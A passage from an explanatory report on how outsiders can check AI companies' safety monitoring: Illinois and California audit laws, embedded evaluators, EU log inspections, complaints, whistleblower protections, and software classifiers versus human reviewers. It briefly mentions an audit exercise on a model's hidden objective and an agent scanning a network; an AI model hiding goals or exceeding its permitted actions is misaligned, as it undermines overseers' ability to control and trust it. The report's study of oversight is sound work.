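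Privacy limits what outsiders can verify. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. But they also cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An auditor who sees only policies and summary figures has a similar handicap, although the exercise concerned a model rather than an alert system.

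### What each outside check can see

| Check | What it can examine | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits in Illinois | Whether a large developer follows its published safety framework | Law enacted; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | The auditors, not the monitoring itself | Law enacted on 9 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly live alerts, logs and threshold changes | Voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |
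| Regulators' inspections | Documents and logs that the authority asks for | EU access to logs of most high-risk systems starts on 2 December 2027 |
| User complaints | Bad results that users notice | Six of the eleven developers explicitly describe a reporting channel |
| Protected staff reports | Internal practices, such as closing alerts unread | Laws in California and Illinois; no provision in New York's RAISE Act |

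Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires this of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification, similar to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

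The auditor must have technical expertise, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same fee whatever the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year. The auditor can read all unredacted material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read it on site. The public gets only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer has 30 days to publish, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

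What the developer has promised largely determines whether such an audit covers the alerts. The Act requires the developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but doesn't prescribe a threshold or a minimum sensitivity. An auditor can check the times in the log against a promise that staff will answer every severe alert within 30 minutes, but has little to check if the developer promises only to monitor its models carefully. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

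The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An audit under SB 315 would therefore not normally examine why a pharmacy chatbot keeps giving wrong doses for children if each error affects only one child.

California has started by regulating auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the bill, which creates an auditor registry, as law from 9 September. According to CIO Dive, the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill together with SB 813, which establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence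 Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation.

Neither law appears to require developers to have their monitoring audited. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, written while SB 813 was still a bill, the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. An analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, also for the Assembly, defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. If the final law keeps that definition, the registry will matter little until California requires such audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step towards more audits being required or expected. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises an earlier text that banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of misconduct by auditors.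 These rules would help customers avoid dishonest auditors, but they wouldn't show whether a particular detector works.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit can miss a threshold that engineers lowered for the auditor's visit and raised again afterwards. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer, could address this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accept them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

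Such evaluators could see more than any other outsider. They could follow an alert from the detector to the decision, draw their own sample of unflagged traffic and ask why last week's threshold was lower than this week's, if the terms of access allow it. The METR and Redwood researchers' scope, for example, did not cover OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator also needs the right to publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval, and some protection against removal for doing so. Even then, someone who works beside a team for a year may come to share its assumptions about which alerts are harmless. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could also narrow or end them when the findings become embarrassing.

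### Inspections, complaints and staff reports

A regulator has powers that an invited evaluator lacks. Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain any logs of a high-risk system that the provider controls. But an inspector can ask the wrong question. When TD Bank told its regulator that it monitored Zelle payments, asking how many alerts this had produced would have been more revealing. Inspectors may also lack the necessary skills. Rao and colleagues cite an expert who says that many US agencies lack critical capacity for overseeing algorithms.

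User complaints give outsiders information that the company didn't select, but only about results. A user whom the company has wrongly banned knows that something went wrong, but a victim usually doesn't know that an alert existed if software closed the case without anyone reading it. Illinois will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, though officials must review the developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

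Staff can see problems that complaints can't reveal. For example, a reviewer knows if her team closes alerts unread before the end of each month, even when every published figure looks good. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Governor of California, 2025). Illinois adds an anonymous reporting channel inside each large developer. The person who reports a problem gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except for reports that accuse them.

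In Illinois, the special protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and who report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Someone who reviews ordinary complaints about a chatbot may not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law may still help her. She would have a better case if her job concerned critical incidents and the company had promised in its framework to read every severe alert, because closing one unread would then break the Act. Protection also doesn't oblige managers to listen, as the warnings from TD Bank's employees showed.

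### Can automated alerts do most of the work?

If human reviewers are slow, expensive and sometimes under pressure to ignore problems, a company might do better to rely mainly on software. Reading all of the chatbot's 1,000,000 daily interactions at five minutes each would take about 10,400 people. Software can check them as they arrive and stop an agent's command before it runs, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Software is also easier to test, because an auditor can run 10,000 planted cases through a detector overnight but can't do the same with a reviewer.

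The opposing argument starts from Rao and colleagues' definition of monitoring as measurement, which doesn't include deciding how to respond. Oversight also includes intervention, which is one reason to supervise agents while they work, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. On this view, a detector can establish that an agent is scanning a network, but it can't judge whether the test that led to the scanning is worth the risk. It also has no authority of its own and isn't accountable to anyone for the harm it misses.

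The objection about authority is the easiest to answer, because a company can give software the power to act, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's classifier. This makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo. A wrongly blocked command delays a programmer by a few minutes, but a mistaken call to the police can do lasting harm, so a person should decide whether to make that call.

A stronger reason to keep people involved is that they can judge purpose, though they don't always judge it well. A fixed rule to stop would have done better than OpenAI's responders did on 27 June, but a person has to decide that such a rule is necessary. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this question, because it tested whether people and software could recognise a dangerous command, not whether the rules for commands were right.

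Consistency can also be a weakness. A classifier that misreads a dialect will misread it every time, for every speaker, while several human reviewers may disagree and draw attention to the problem. Software can change suddenly too, as MagicSchool found after its vendor's upgrade.

Adding a reviewer to an automated process may do very little for accountability. If she has five minutes per alert and can only confirm or dismiss it, she may get the blame for a result she could hardly influence. The managers who chose the threshold and the number of staff had more control, so they should answer for it.

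The evidence therefore favours software for most clear, reversible decisions about single cases, and people for setting thresholds, handling exceptions, stopping a service and warning those at risk. These people still need to read some ordinary cases, or they will gradually lose the knowledge to set good thresholds. They will also have the most to gain from a flattering report. As a company automates more of its reviews, an auditor should spend less time on individual verdicts and more on the history of the thresholds, including who approved each change and how many extra violations whoever approved it expected to miss.
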